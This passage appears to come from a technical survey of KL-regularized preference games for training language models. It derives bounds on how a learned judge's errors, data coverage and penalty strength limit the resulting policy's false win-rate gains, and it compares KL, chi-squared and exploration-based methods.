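Solving the equilibrium condition for this example shows that red is the most likely answer when τ is above 0.3/log 2, or about 0.43, and blue is the most likely when τ is below it. At τ = 0.1, the policy picks blue 64% of the time, red 31% and green 5%. At τ = 0.01, it picks blue about 99.99% of the time. In the experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, RLHF almost always chose red, while self-play chose blue.

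How much of the Condorcet winner the penalty can suppress depends on how often the reference produces it. Suppose y* beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + m. A rival that always answers y* then beats π_τ with probability at least 1/2 + m(1 − π_τ(y*)), and by the earlier formula this can't exceed 1/2 + τ log(1/π_ref(y*)). Therefore

1 − π_τ(y*) ≤ τ log(1/π_ref(y*)) / m.

With m = 0.1 and τ = 0.008, if the reference policy produces y* 1% of the time, the anchored policy produces it at least 63% of the time. If y* is much rarer under the reference, the bound guarantees nothing.

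Vojnović gives a more general guarantee of the same kind, that the anchored policy wins at least a fraction 1/2 − τ log(1/π_min) of comparisons against any rival, where π_min is the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. This is informative only if τ log(1/π_min) is below 1/2. At τ = 0.008, that requires every possible response to have a probability above e^(−62.5) under the reference policy, but language models assign many ordinary paragraphs a lower probability.

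The penalty also makes the size of each majority matter. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that the unpenalized game remains Condorcet consistent under any distortion of the true preferences that keeps the payoff at or above its tie value when the true preference is above one half, and strictly below that value when the preference is below one half. A learned judge can therefore get every margin wrong and the game will still select the right response, provided that the judge gets the majorities right. This no longer holds with a penalty. With two responses and τ = 0.008, a 60% majority multiplies the winner's odds by about 270,000, but the same majority reported as 51% multiplies them by only 3.5.

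Shi and colleagues also study the case with no Condorcet winner. Voting theorists then look for the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Without a penalty, the equilibrium is guaranteed to use only responses from the Smith set if P̂(y ≻ y') and P̂(y' ≻ y) add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in practical use don't ensure this. With a penalty, responses outside the Smith set also keep some probability.

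How much these losses matter is debatable. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of at least three annotators, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists goes to zero as the number of responses grows. Their theorem assumes that no response is more than a fixed factor more popular than another. That assumption fails if every possible string of text counts as a response, since most strings are gibberish. Among many answers of similar quality, though, a Condorcet winner may well be uncommon.

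Other voting criteria still hold under the penalty. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists four results that Korkmaz proved for the KL-regularized equilibrium, including approximate resistance to strategic voting and population consistency. Population consistency means that if two groups of raters each lead to the same policy, pooling them does too. This holds because the logarithm of the equilibrium condition is linear in P̂, so a policy that satisfies the condition for both groups also satisfies it for their average.

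However, the penalized game can't keep every property of the unpenalized one. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that only maximal lotteries, the unanchored equilibria, satisfy both population consistency and a second axiom, which requires that adding a near-copy of a response not change how the group of similar responses fares against the others. An anchored policy satisfies the second axiom when the copies split the original's reference probability, but if a copy adds reference probability, the whole group gains.

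### When the judge's winner is a mistake

All these voting criteria use P̂, the judge's preferences, as the votes. Condorcet consistency therefore means choosing the response that the judge prefers to every alternative, which is useful only if people would choose the same response.

Suppose P̂ wrongly ranks one rare response above all others, perhaps an odd string of text unlike anything in the comparison data. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, always producing this response is then the only unanchored equilibrium. Since the reference policy has no other equilibrium to select, the anchored policy puts all its probability on the mistake as τ goes to zero. The bound on distance still holds but offers little protection. If the reference produces the response once in a billion times, the bound is log(10⁹), or about 21 nats, which is exactly the distance from the reference to a policy that produces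 nothing else.

P̂ may also prefer a whole group of bad responses to every ordinary one, in which case the unanchored equilibrium uses only that group. If the group contains a cycle and has no overall winner, the policy will mix several bad responses, so varied output doesn't show that the judge is right.

A very weak penalty is much less dangerous if some unanchored equilibrium lies close to the reference. In the three-response cycle, the policy stays within 0.61 nats of the reference for every τ. But that distance depends on which responses P̂ favors among all possible texts. If the judge mistakenly favors a rare response, only a large enough τ keeps the policy close to the reference, and how large depends on the response's rarity and the size of the judge's error.

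## Does the penalty strength bound exploitation of the preference model?

The penalty limits how much a policy can gain from the preference model's errors, but the limit loosens exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. At τ = 0.008, as in the experiments by Munos and colleagues, the limit is too loose to rule out that the policy's whole advantage comes from those errors.

The argument below relates the penalty to density ratios, then density ratios to win rates. The density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is how many times more likely a response y is under the policy π than under the reference policy π_ref. Results without a named source are short derivations from the equilibrium condition, not published theorems.

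### How far the penalty lets the policy move

Taking logarithms of the equilibrium condition gives

log(π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) = P̂(y ≻ π_τ)/τ − log Z.

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π_τ. The left side becomes KL(π_τ‖π_ref), and the win rate becomes 1/2 because the policy ties with itself:

KL(π_τ‖π_ref) = 1/(2τ) − log Z.

Averaging over responses drawn from π_ref instead gives

−KL(π_ref‖π_τ) = P̂(π_ref ≻ π_τ)/τ − log Z.

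Subtract this equation from the previous one and multiply by τ. Since P̂(π_ref ≻ π_τ) = 1 − P̂(π_τ ≻ π_ref), the result is

τ [KL(π_τ‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_τ)] = P̂(π_τ ≻ π_ref) − 1/2.

The policy's gain in win rate over the reference, under the preference model, equals τ times the sum of the two divergences. The gain can't exceed 1/2 and neither divergence can be negative, so KL(π_τ‖π_ref) is at most 1/(2τ). This holds for each prompt separately, even when training uses a single τ for all of them.

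Developers can also use the identity to check a training run, because they can estimate the win rate and both divergences by sampling. At τ = 0.008, if a policy wins 75% of comparisons with the reference, the two divergences should sum to about 31 nats. If the sum is very different, training has not reached the anchored equilibrium.

The density ratio π_τ(y)/π_ref(y) also has an upper limit of e^(1/τ), the counterpart of Vojnović's lower limit of e^(−1/τ). The ratio equals exp(P̂(y ≻ π_τ)/τ) divided by Z. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the numerator lies between 1 and e^(1/τ), and so does Z, because it is an average of such terms. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this upper limit as a lemma that covers both the preference game and RLHF with rewards between 0 and 1.

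In tabular self-play that starts from the reference policy, the same cap holds at every step, even if training stops early. Each update adds the latest win rates to the exponent and shrinks the weight on older ones, and the total weight never exceeds 1/τ. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this in *Beyond Pessimism*. The guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, because a change to shared parameters can also raise the probability of responses that training never sampled.

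At τ = 0.008 the caps are 62.5 nats and e^125 (about 2 × 10⁵⁴). These caps don't rule out a policy that always answers with the same short paragraph of about 60 tokens, if each token has a probability of around e^(−1) under the reference.

### From density ratios to false wins

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the judge on pairs of responses that both come from the reference policy:

ε² = E[(P̂(y ≻ y') − P*(y ≻ y'))²].

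With ε = 0.05, the judge is typically off by about five percentage points on such pairs. The false gain is the policy's win rate against the reference under P̂ minus its win rate under P*. Write w(y) for the density ratio of π_τ and Δ(y, y') for the judge's error on a pair. Then

false gain = E[w(y) Δ(y, y')],

where both responses come from π_ref and the factor w(y) corrects for the fact that π_τ would have drawn y more or less often. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

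false gain ≤ √E[w(y)²] · ε.

The average of w² under the reference equals the average of w under π_τ, a quantity called the coverage. An average can't exceed the largest value, which is at most e^(1/τ), so

false gain ≤ ε · e^(1/(2τ)).

This bound covers only comparisons with the reference, but the game is meant to find a policy that performs well against other policies. When the opponent is another policy, both responses need a correction factor. If the opponent's density ratios have the same cap, the bound becomes ε · e^(1/τ).

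For ε = 0.05 the numbers are:

| τ | Cap on KL (nats) | Cap on density ratio | Largest false gain against the reference | Largest false gain against another anchored policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 8 points | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 14 points | 37 points |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 148 | 61 points | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5 | 22,000 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.008 | 62.5 | 2 × 10⁵⁴ | no limit | no limit |

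"No limit" means that the bound is above 100 percentage points, which no false gain can exceed. The bound is informative only if τ is above about 0.17 against the reference, or above about 0.33 against another anchored policy.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses the same ε and Cauchy–Schwarz step for a method that samples responses from a fixed model and computes an equilibrium among them. Its game has no penalty for leaving the reference, so the coverage in its bound can be as large as one over the probability of the reference's least likely response. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in general. Anchoring replaces this worst-case coverage with e^(1/τ), which is far smaller for a model that can write any string of text, but still very large when τ is small.

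The exponential appears because the KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of the density ratio, while the bound on the false gain depends on the average of the ratio itself. A rare response that the policy makes a million times more likely adds only 13.8 nats times its new probability to the KL divergence. For the same reason, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to a learned scalar reward, and instead penalizes the chi-squared divergence, which equals the coverage minus one.

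If the judge can't represent the true preferences, some of the error ε remains however many comparisons people make. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that the judge can represent them. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for persistent error but studies only scalar rewards. The bounds above hold for any source of error, as long as ε includes it.

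### A rare response that the judge overrates

Bounds from inequalities like Cauchy–Schwarz are often loose, so it helps to solve a case exactly. Suppose a class of unusual responses has total probability p under the reference policy. The judge gives each of them a probability a of beating any response outside the class, and treats all other pairs as ties. Let q be the probability of the class under π_τ.

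As with two single responses, the gap in win rate between the class and everything else is a − 1/2, whatever q is. The odds of the class therefore grow by a factor of e^((a − 1/2)/τ), which means that

logit q = logit p + (a − 1/2)/τ,

where logit p is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

| τ | q if p is one in a million and a = 1 | q if p is one in a million and a = 0.6 | q if p is one in a trillion and a = 1 |
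|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.0003% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.0007% | 0.000002% |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 0.015% | 7% |
| 0.008 | almost 100% | 21% | almost 100% |

The class's share of the policy's output rises abruptly as τ falls. It reaches half when τ equals (a − 1/2)/log((1 − p)/p), which is about 0.036 in the first column of results. Lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the share from 2% to 99.8%, so a developer who finds no problem at one penalty strength has learned little about a penalty half as strong.

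Suppose people always prefer an ordinary response to one from the class, the opposite of the judge's preference. With p at one in a million, about two in a million reference pairs contain one response of each kind, so ε is only 0.0014. A test set of 100,000 pairs drawn from the reference would probably contain no such pair, so the judge would appear to make no errors. Yet at τ = 0.02, the anchored policy beats the reference in nearly every comparison under P̂ and loses nearly every one under P*.

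### Rare improvements face the same penalty

The formula for q depends on p, a and τ, but not on whether the judge is right. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem correctly once in a million attempts, and the judge prefers the right solution every time. At τ = 0.05, the anchored policy solves the problem 2% of the time. If the class instead consists of convincing nonsense that the judge prefers just as strongly, the policy produces that 2% of the time too. Changing τ affects both rates equally, lowering them when the penalty is stronger and raising them when it is weaker.

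The penalty suppresses small judged advantages more than large ones, and it keeps responses that are rare under the reference policy rarer than common ones with the same win rate. This is useful if the judge's mistakes tend to be small, or if rare responses with high win rates are usually mistakes. The second condition is plausible for a judge trained mostly on the reference policy's own output. But it is an assumption about the judge and the reference policy, and it is less plausible when training is meant to make the model do things the reference policy almost never manages.

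Choosing τ can't establish which rare responses are good. Developers would need new human comparisons, ideally of the responses whose density ratios have risen most, because the policy now relies on those most heavily and the original data covered them least.

### How accurate must the judge be?

A better proof could still make weak penalties look safer than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound suggests, and to some extent one does.

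Let d(y) be the judge's average error when it compares y with responses from the reference policy. The false gain is the average of d over responses drawn from π_τ. Treat d as the reward in the RLHF objective and 1/λ as the penalty strength, for some number λ > 0. No policy can push that objective above (1/λ) log E[e^(λd)], where the average runs over reference responses. Therefore

false gain ≤ (KL(π_τ‖π_ref) + log E[e^(λd)]) / λ.

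The judge's errors lie between −1 and 1, which implies e^(λd) ≤ 1 + λd + e^λ d². Under the reference policy, d averages zero, because the error on y against y' cancels the error on y' against y. The average of d² is at most ε². The logarithm is therefore at most log(1 + ε²e^λ), and choosing λ = 2 log(1/ε) turns this into log 2:

false gain ≤ (KL(π_τ‖π_ref) + log 2) / (2 log(1/ε)).

Since the divergence is at most 1/(2τ), this bound grows only in proportion to 1/τ. With ε = 0.05, it is informative for τ above about 0.09, instead of 0.17. Its weakness is the logarithm in the denominator, which means that reducing the judge's error from 0.05 to 0.0025 only halves the main term.

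In either version, a weak penalty requires an extremely accurate judge. The new bound is informative only if the judge's error ε is below roughly e^(−1/(4τ)), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at τ = 0.008.

No other argument that uses only ε and τ could improve much on that requirement. In the earlier example, the judge has a rare class exactly backwards. If that class has probability e^(−62.5) under the reference, it makes up half of the policy's output at τ = 0.008, and the false gain is 50 percentage points. The judge's error ε is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, only twice the level at which the bound starts to work.

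This is a worst case, in which the judge makes its largest possible mistake on the responses where a mistake does the most harm. Real judges may make milder mistakes, but a small ε doesn't guarantee that.

### Real improvements can help an error spread

In the two-class example, the density ratio of the overrated class never exceeds e^(1/(2τ)), which is well below the general cap of e^(1/τ). With a third class of responses, the ratio can get much closer to the cap.

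Let τ be 0.05. The reference policy almost always gives ordinary answers, occasionally better ones, and very rarely ones that the judge overrates. The judge always prefers a better answer to an ordinary one, and an overrated answer to both. People also always prefer a better answer to an ordinary one, but they always prefer both to an overrated one.

| | Reference policy | Anchored equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
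| Ordinary | 99.9% | 10% |
| Better | 0.1% | 80% |
| Overrated | 15 in a billion | 10% |

If the better answers didn't exist, the overrated ones would reach only 0.03%. They do so much better here because the opponent has improved. Against a policy that mostly gives ordinary answers, an ordinary answer wins half the time and an overrated one wins every time, a gap of 0.5. Once the opponent mostly gives better answers, ordinary answers win only 5% of comparisons while overrated ones still win 95%, a gap of 0.9. The odds of an overrated answer relative to an ordinary one are multiplied by the exponential of the gap divided by τ, so the wider gap raises that factor from e^10 to e^18.

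In this example, the judge's error ε on reference pairs is about 0.00017. The false gain is 10 percentage points, which is nearly 600 times as large. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows a factor of up to 22,000, so it is loose here, but not unreasonably so.

The policy would also pass a simple human check, since it beats the reference 95% of the time under P̂ and 85% of the time under P*, and people would confirm that it is a large improvement. But one answer in ten is of a kind that loses to everything else. To notice this, developers would have to look at individual losing answers, or at answers with the highest density ratios, rather than at the overall win rate.

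### If the judge is accurate everywhere

The exponential factors come from measuring the judge's error only on reference pairs. If P̂ is instead within δ of P* on *every* pair of responses, then any policy's win rate against another under P̂ is within δ of its win rate under P*, so the false gain is at most δ with or without a penalty.

In this case, the penalty adds stability by keeping the equilibrium under P̂ close to the one under P*. Without it, a tiny error can change the policy completely. If people prefer one of two responses 50.1% of the time and the judge's estimate is 49.9%, the unanchored equilibrium always gives the less preferred response.

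Write π_τ* for the anchored equilibrium under the true preferences P*. The two equilibrium conditions give

log(π_τ(y)/π_τ*(y)) = [P̂(y ≻ π_τ) − P*(y ≻ π_τ*)]/τ + a constant.

Average both sides over π_τ, average them again over π_τ*, and subtract. The left side becomes KL(π_τ‖π_τ*) + KL(π_τ*‖π_τ). To handle the right side, add and subtract P̂(y ≻ π_τ*), which splits the bracket into two parts:

- **The change of opponent**, P̂(y ≻ π_τ) − P̂(y ≻ π_τ*). Its contribution is P̂(π_τ ≻ π_τ) − P̂(π_τ ≻ π_τ*) − P̂(π_τ* ≻ π_τ) + P̂(π_τ* ≻ π_τ*). The middle two win rates add up to 1 and the outer two are each 1/2, so everything cancels.
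- **The judge's error**, P̂(y ≻ π_τ*) − P*(y ≻ π_τ*). This lies between −δ and δ, so its averages under the two policies differ by at most 2δ·TV. Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses.

The two divergences therefore add up to at most 2δ·TV/τ. By Pinsker's inequality, each of them is at least 2·TV², so 4·TV² ≤ 2δ·TV/τ, and

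TV ≤ δ/(2τ).

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general lemma that reduces to this bound when both players use the same policy. Their version makes explicit that the error matters only after averaging over an opponent who plays the true equilibrium π_τ*, so a judge can be badly wrong about some pairs as long as, for each response, its errors average out against that opponent.

With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the probability of any kind of response differs by at most 25 percentage points between the two equilibria. The bound becomes uninformative once δ reaches 2τ. At τ = 0.008, that happens when the judge's error on a single response can reach 1.6 percentage points.

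Small uniform errors also have little effect in the penalized game. Under P̂, a rival π scores exactly 1/2 − τ KL(π‖π_τ) against the anchored policy. Switching to P* adds the average under π of P*(y ≻ π_τ) − P̂(y ≻ π_τ), a difference that averages zero under π_τ. By Pinsker's inequality, the rival therefore gains at most δ√(2 KL(π‖π_τ)) from the switch. The penalty still subtracts τ per nat, so the rival's score can exceed 1/2 by at most δ²/(2τ). With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this is 1.25 percentage points.

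In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound, also proportional to the squared error, for a model in which preferences depend on features of the two responses. Their proof works for any strongly convex penalty, so this robustness isn't specific to KL.

The stability bound depends on 1/τ, which is far milder than a dependence on e^(1/τ), but it requires a much stronger assumption. It assumes that the judge is right about every response a policy might produce, which rules out even a rare overrated response. Comparisons drawn from the reference policy can't establish this, because they can only show that the judge is right on average about ordinary responses.

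### Risk-sensitive preference games

Another approach is to change the payoff. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average win rate with a convex risk measure, a tool from finance that can give extra weight to bad outcomes, for example by averaging over only the worst 10%. Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against every opposing response, while another always beats half of them and beats the rest 20% of the time. Both have an average win rate of 60%, but a risk-averse player prefers the first because its win rate doesn't vary.

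The equilibrium condition keeps its form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/τ),

where R(y) is the risk-adjusted win rate of y against the equilibrium policy. Since a risk measure isn't linear, the two players' payoffs need no longer add up to a constant, and that property is what lets developers train one policy against itself. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play remains valid anyway. They rely on translation invariance, which means that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk-adjusted value. The game still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy.

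Horwitz and colleagues designed these games to address policies that do well on average but fail badly for some prompts or users. They report no statistically significant drop in win rate from the risk adjustment, and higher win rates on safety. But in the two-class example above, the risk adjustment does nothing about a judge that overrates a rare response. An overrated response's chance of winning is exactly a − 1/2 higher than an ordinary response's, whatever the opponent's response. By translation invariance, their risk-adjusted values also differ by a − 1/2, so the formula for q is the same however risk-averse the players are. A risk-averse player discounts responses that do well against some opponents and badly against others, but the judge's error gives the overrated response the same advantage against all of them.

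The framework also allows a risk measure over groups, such as different annotators or categories of harm. If developers used separately trained judges as the groups, a response that only some judges liked would receive a lower value, and the penalty would no longer be the only limit on exploitation. This would help against mistakes the judges make independently, but judges trained on the same comparisons may well share mistakes about responses absent from those comparisons.

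## What must the comparison data cover for the guarantee to hold?

A learned judge is reliable only on comparisons like those in its training data. With a scalar reward, data that covers one good policy can be enough. A preference game needs broader coverage, because a policy counts as good only if no rival beats it, and the data may not include responses from a rival that does.

The previous section used coverage, the average density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π. When both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, coverage measures how well the data represent π, and lower values are better. The reference itself has coverage 1. A policy that always gives the same response has coverage 2.5 if the reference gives that response with probability 40%, and coverage of one million if the probability is one in a million. As a rule of thumb, n comparisons drawn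 from the reference are about as informative about a policy with coverage C as n/C comparisons drawn from that policy.

### Why one good policy is enough for a scalar reward

Suppose developers estimate each policy's average reward and know how large the error of each estimate could be. They subtract the possible error from the estimate and choose the policy with the highest result. This approach is called pessimism. For any other policy π*,

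true reward of the chosen policy ≥ its estimate − its possible error ≥ estimate for π* − possible error for π* ≥ true reward of π* − 2 × possible error for π*.

Only the error for π* remains. The chosen policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover most other policies badly. Huang and colleagues proved such a guarantee for Bradley–Terry preferences, in which the chosen policy falls short of π* by an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the coverage of π*. Methods that maximize the estimated reward without pessimism typically need data that cover every policy they might choose.

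In a game, the value of π* is its worst win rate against any rival. A pessimistic estimate of that value has to allow for every rival that the data don't rule out. If the data don't cover some rival, the estimate for π* is low, however well they cover π* itself.

### Four responses that no dataset can sort out

Huang and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable. Under general preferences, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of a minimax winner, their term for an unanchored equilibrium. Their proof uses one prompt and four responses. People are indifferent among a, b and c. The reference policy produces, say, a and b 40% of the time each and c 20% of the time, and it never produces d. There are two possibilities for how d compares with the others:

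| Win rate against d | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0% |
| b | 0% | 50% |
| c | 100% | 0% |

In World 1, always answering a is a minimax winner, because a ties with everything. In World 2, the same is true of b. Each of these policies has a coverage of 2.5, and the proof works for any value down to 2. But the data look the same in both worlds, because d never appears. More comparisons don't help, and neither does knowing that one of these two worlds is the true one.

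A policy that always answers a loses every comparison with d in World 2, and one that always answers b does so in World 1. Mixing responses helps only to a degree. Suppose that no rival wins more than 1/2 + g against a policy π in either world. Against rivals that always play d in World 1, c in World 1 and d in World 2, this requires

π(b) − π(c) ≤ 2g, π(d) ≤ 2g, π(a) + π(c) ≤ 2g.

Adding the inequalities, with the last one counted twice, gives 1 + π(a) ≤ 8g, so g is at least 1/8. Whatever policy the algorithm returns, some rival wins at least 62.5% of the time in one of the two worlds. The best compromise, which answers b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, only just achieves this. (The published theorem relies on a general statistical lemma and gives a weaker figure, equivalent to 53%.)

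The argument still works if d has a tiny but nonzero probability p under the reference policy. The chance that d appears in n comparisons is at most 2np. If p is one in a trillion and there are a million comparisons, that chance is at most two in a million.

### What the KL penalty changes

The impossibility theorem applies to the game without a KL penalty. In the anchored game, d has an infinite KL penalty because the reference policy never produces it, so neither player uses it. The other three responses tie, so the anchored equilibrium is the reference policy in both worlds for any τ, and finding it requires no data. But d beats this policy 60% of the time in World 1 and 80% of the time in World 2. The penalty removes the difficulty by narrowing the guarantee to opponents whose KL penalty is finite, which excludes any that play d.

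How much probability a rival policy can put on d depends on τ. A best response in the anchored game has density ratios of at most e^(1/τ), so it can produce d with probability at most p·e^(1/τ), where p is d's probability under the reference policy. If p is one in a trillion, the limit is 0.05% at τ = 0.05, and d hardly matters. At τ = 0.02 the limit is above 100%, so d could make up most of a best response's output even though the comparison data almost certainly lack it. The anchored guarantee therefore requires the data to cover every rival whose density ratios are at most e^(1/τ), which includes nearly all rivals when the penalty is weak.

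### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues make the cap much lower by penalizing coverage directly. In the notation used here, their penalty is

τ · [(coverage − 1)/2 + KL(π‖π_ref)].

The first term is half the chi-squared divergence. It limits large density ratios, while the KL term keeps every probability above zero, which simplifies training.

To see the effect, write w(y) for the density ratio of the policy that maximizes a reward r minus this penalty. It satisfies

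w(y) + log w(y) = r(y)/τ + a constant.

Density ratios average 1 under the reference, so at least one response has w ≤ 1, and for that response the left side is at most 1. If all rewards lie within a range R, the left side is at most 1 + R/τ for every other response. When w is above 1, log w is positive, so w can't exceed 1 + R/τ. With KL alone, the left side would be log w, and the cap would be e^(R/τ).

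In a preference game the reward is a win rate, so R is at most 1. At τ = 0.1 the density ratio can reach 11, compared with 22,000 under KL. At τ = 0.008 it can reach 126. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the previous section then limits the false gain against the reference to ε√(1 + 1/τ). For a judge with ε = 0.05, the limit is 17 percentage points at τ = 0.1 and 56 points at τ = 0.008. Under KL, the same bound gave no limit at either value. Against another policy with the same cap on its density ratio, the limit is 55 points at τ = 0.1, and there is still no limit at τ = 0.008.

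The chi-squared divergence suits this purpose because it determines how well accuracy under the reference transfers to another policy. A policy with coverage C can have a false gain of at most ε√C, and the penalty charges it at least τ(C − 1)/2. The gain grows with the square root of C and the charge grows with C, so for every policy

false gain − penalty ≤ ε²/(2τ) + τ/2.

With ε and τ both at 0.05, judge errors can raise a policy's penalized score against the reference by at most 5 percentage points. The penalty thus acts as a form of pessimism, without requiring the possible error to be computed for each policy. A KL penalty is too weak to do the same. At τ = 0.02, a policy that always gives a response with reference probability one in a million receives a KL penalty of 0.28, while its gain in estimated win rate can be as high as 0.5. The chi-squared term penalizes the same policy by 10,000.

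The lower cap applies to good responses too. In the previous section's example, the reference policy solved a hard problem once in a million attempts, and KL anchoring with τ = 0.05 raised this to 2%. Under the chi-squared penalty with the same τ, the rate can't exceed 21 in a million. Reaching 2% would need a τ of about 0.00005, which would make the bound on false gains useless for a judge with ε = 0.05. So a chi-squared penalty suits training that mostly chooses among responses the reference policy already gives fairly often.

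### Covering the rivals that matter

Huang and colleagues also used this penalty in iterative χPO, their algorithm for preference games. It first fits a preference model to n labeled comparisons by least squares. It then runs mirror descent against the current policy, as in the self-play methods described earlier, but with the combined chi-squared and KL penalty in place of KL alone. Each round requires only a regression on m unlabeled pairs of reference responses, and the algorithm outputs an average of the policies from all rounds. The target is the unanchored equilibrium, so the penalty weight shrinks as the data grows.

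Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is that for every C ≥ 1,

gap ≤ missed(C) + C · (V/√m + 1/√n).

The gap measures how far the best rival's win rate against the learned policy exceeds one half. V bounds the rewards that the algorithm's policies imply. The term missed(C) measures how much better the best of all rivals does against the learned policy than the best rival whose halved chi-squared divergence from the reference is at most C on every prompt.

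The data need to cover only one rival that does nearly as well as any other against the policy the algorithm returns. Huang and colleagues call this local coverage. It is weaker than unilateral coverage, a condition from earlier work on two-player games. Unilateral coverage bounds the product of two density ratios, one for any response a rival can give and one for any response the minimax winner can give.

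In the four-response example, if the algorithm returns b in World 1, only d beats it, and no finite C includes a rival that plays d. The bound therefore correctly gives no guarantee. If the reference had produced d 10% of the time, a C of 4.5 would have been enough to make missed(C) zero. When missed(C) is zero, the bound is proportional to C/√n, so doubling C quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

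Developers can't check local coverage from the original data, because missed(C) depends on how people would judge responses that aren't in the data. The theorem also assumes that the preference model can represent the true preferences exactly, and that the available policies include the exact solution of each round's optimization problem.

### Covering every response

The sampling method of Hosseini and colleagues from the previous section, called Best-of-Nash, draws its answer from the judge's equilibrium among N reference responses. Their analysis makes no assumption about which rivals matter, so it has to use universal coverage, the highest coverage that any policy could have. They define the gap as twice the best rival's true win rate minus one, and prove that it is at most

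3ε × universal coverage.

The coverage appears without a square root because neither player is the reference policy, so both responses need a correction factor.

Universal coverage is one over the probability of the reference policy's rarest response. No policy's density ratio can be higher, since no probability exceeds 1. A policy that always gives the rarest response reaches this maximum. For text, the 60-token paragraph from the previous section is enough to put universal coverage above 10²⁶, so the bound would be informative only if the judge's error were below about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

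The theorem also requires N to be at least 4 log(2/ε) times the universal coverage. Hosseini and colleagues draw 64 responses in most of their experiments. With ε = 0.05, that satisfies the requirement only if the model has at most four possible responses to the prompt, so the theorem doesn't explain any results the method achieves on real text.

A matching lower bound shows that a better proof could not remove the dependence on universal coverage. Suppose there are K equally likely responses, so universal coverage is K. The judge scores y₁ as beating every other response by a small margin δ, and all other pairs as ties. The truth could be either that y₁ beats y₂ by 3δ or that y₂ beats y₁ by δ. In both cases, the judge is off by 2δ on this pair and right about every other pair, so ε = 2√2·δ/K.

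A policy that plays y₁ with probability p has a gap of at least 2(1 − p)δ in the first world and 2pδ in the second. At least one of these is δ or more, where δ = εK/(2√2). The judge's output is identical in both worlds, so no algorithm that relies on it can guarantee a gap below δ. An error on one pair among K² barely affects ε, but it can change which response is unbeatable. The proof covers only reference policies that produce all responses equally often, and judges with ε of at most about 0.47/K.

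For scalar rewards, Hosseini and colleagues cite an optimal rate proportional to the reward model's error times the square root of a single policy's coverage. If the policy to match has a coverage of 100, errors grow by a factor of about 10. In a game with a universal coverage of 10,000, they can grow by a factor of several thousand.

### Collecting comparisons during training

In the four-response example, a single comparison between c and d would show which world is the true one, since c always wins in World 1 and always loses in World 2. An algorithm with a fixed dataset can't collect that comparison, but online methods can, because they gather new comparisons as the policy changes. The theory assumes that these labels reflect the true preferences P*. If a fixed learned judge supplies them instead, more exploration only locates the equilibrium under P̂ more accurately and doesn't correct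 the judge's errors.

Ye and colleagues studied both settings in 2024, for the KL-penalized game. Their method for fixed data keeps every preference model that fits the comparisons well, then picks the policy with the best worst case over those models and all rivals. Huang and colleagues note that this method needs a coverage condition similar to their own and is computationally inefficient. The online version trains a second policy alongside the main one, chosen to make comparisons between the two as uncertain as possible. For this version, Ye and colleagues obtained regret, the sum of the policy's gaps over T rounds, proportional to √T, so the average gap shrinks like 1/√T. Their algorithm must explicitly estimate a preference model and solve the whole game in each round.

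Simpler self-play methods such as INPO also collect new comparisons, but only on responses the current policy tends to produce. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, proved that this approach can fail badly when the penalty weight τ is small. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO's gap stays above a fixed constant until the total number of samples exceeds about δe^(1/(4τ))/4. For δ = 0.1, that is 6,700 samples at τ = 0.02 and 9 × 10¹¹ at τ = 0.008. At τ = 0.1 it is less than one sample, so the bound is informative only for small τ.

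The two-class formula from the previous section suggests how this happens. Suppose people always prefer one particular response to all others, which tie among themselves, and the reference produces it with probability e^(−1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.02, that is about one in 270,000. The true equilibrium multiplies the response's odds by e^(1/(2τ)), to about 270,000 to 1 in its favor, so the equilibrium policy gives it almost every time. Yet a training run that starts from the reference gets no signal to move toward this response until a sample contains it.

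The remedy proposed by Nan and colleagues, called ENPO, adds deliberate exploration. In each round it does three things:

- **Collects pairs.** One response comes from an earlier policy and the other from an explorer policy. New comparisons then estimate how often each collected response beats the current policy.
- **Updates the policy.** A least-squares fit approximates a mirror-descent step. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the current policy's own samples, which keeps the step small.
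- **Chooses the next explorer.** The algorithm looks for responses on which the new policy could still differ most from some alternative policy, relative to how much the two differ on the pairs collected so far.

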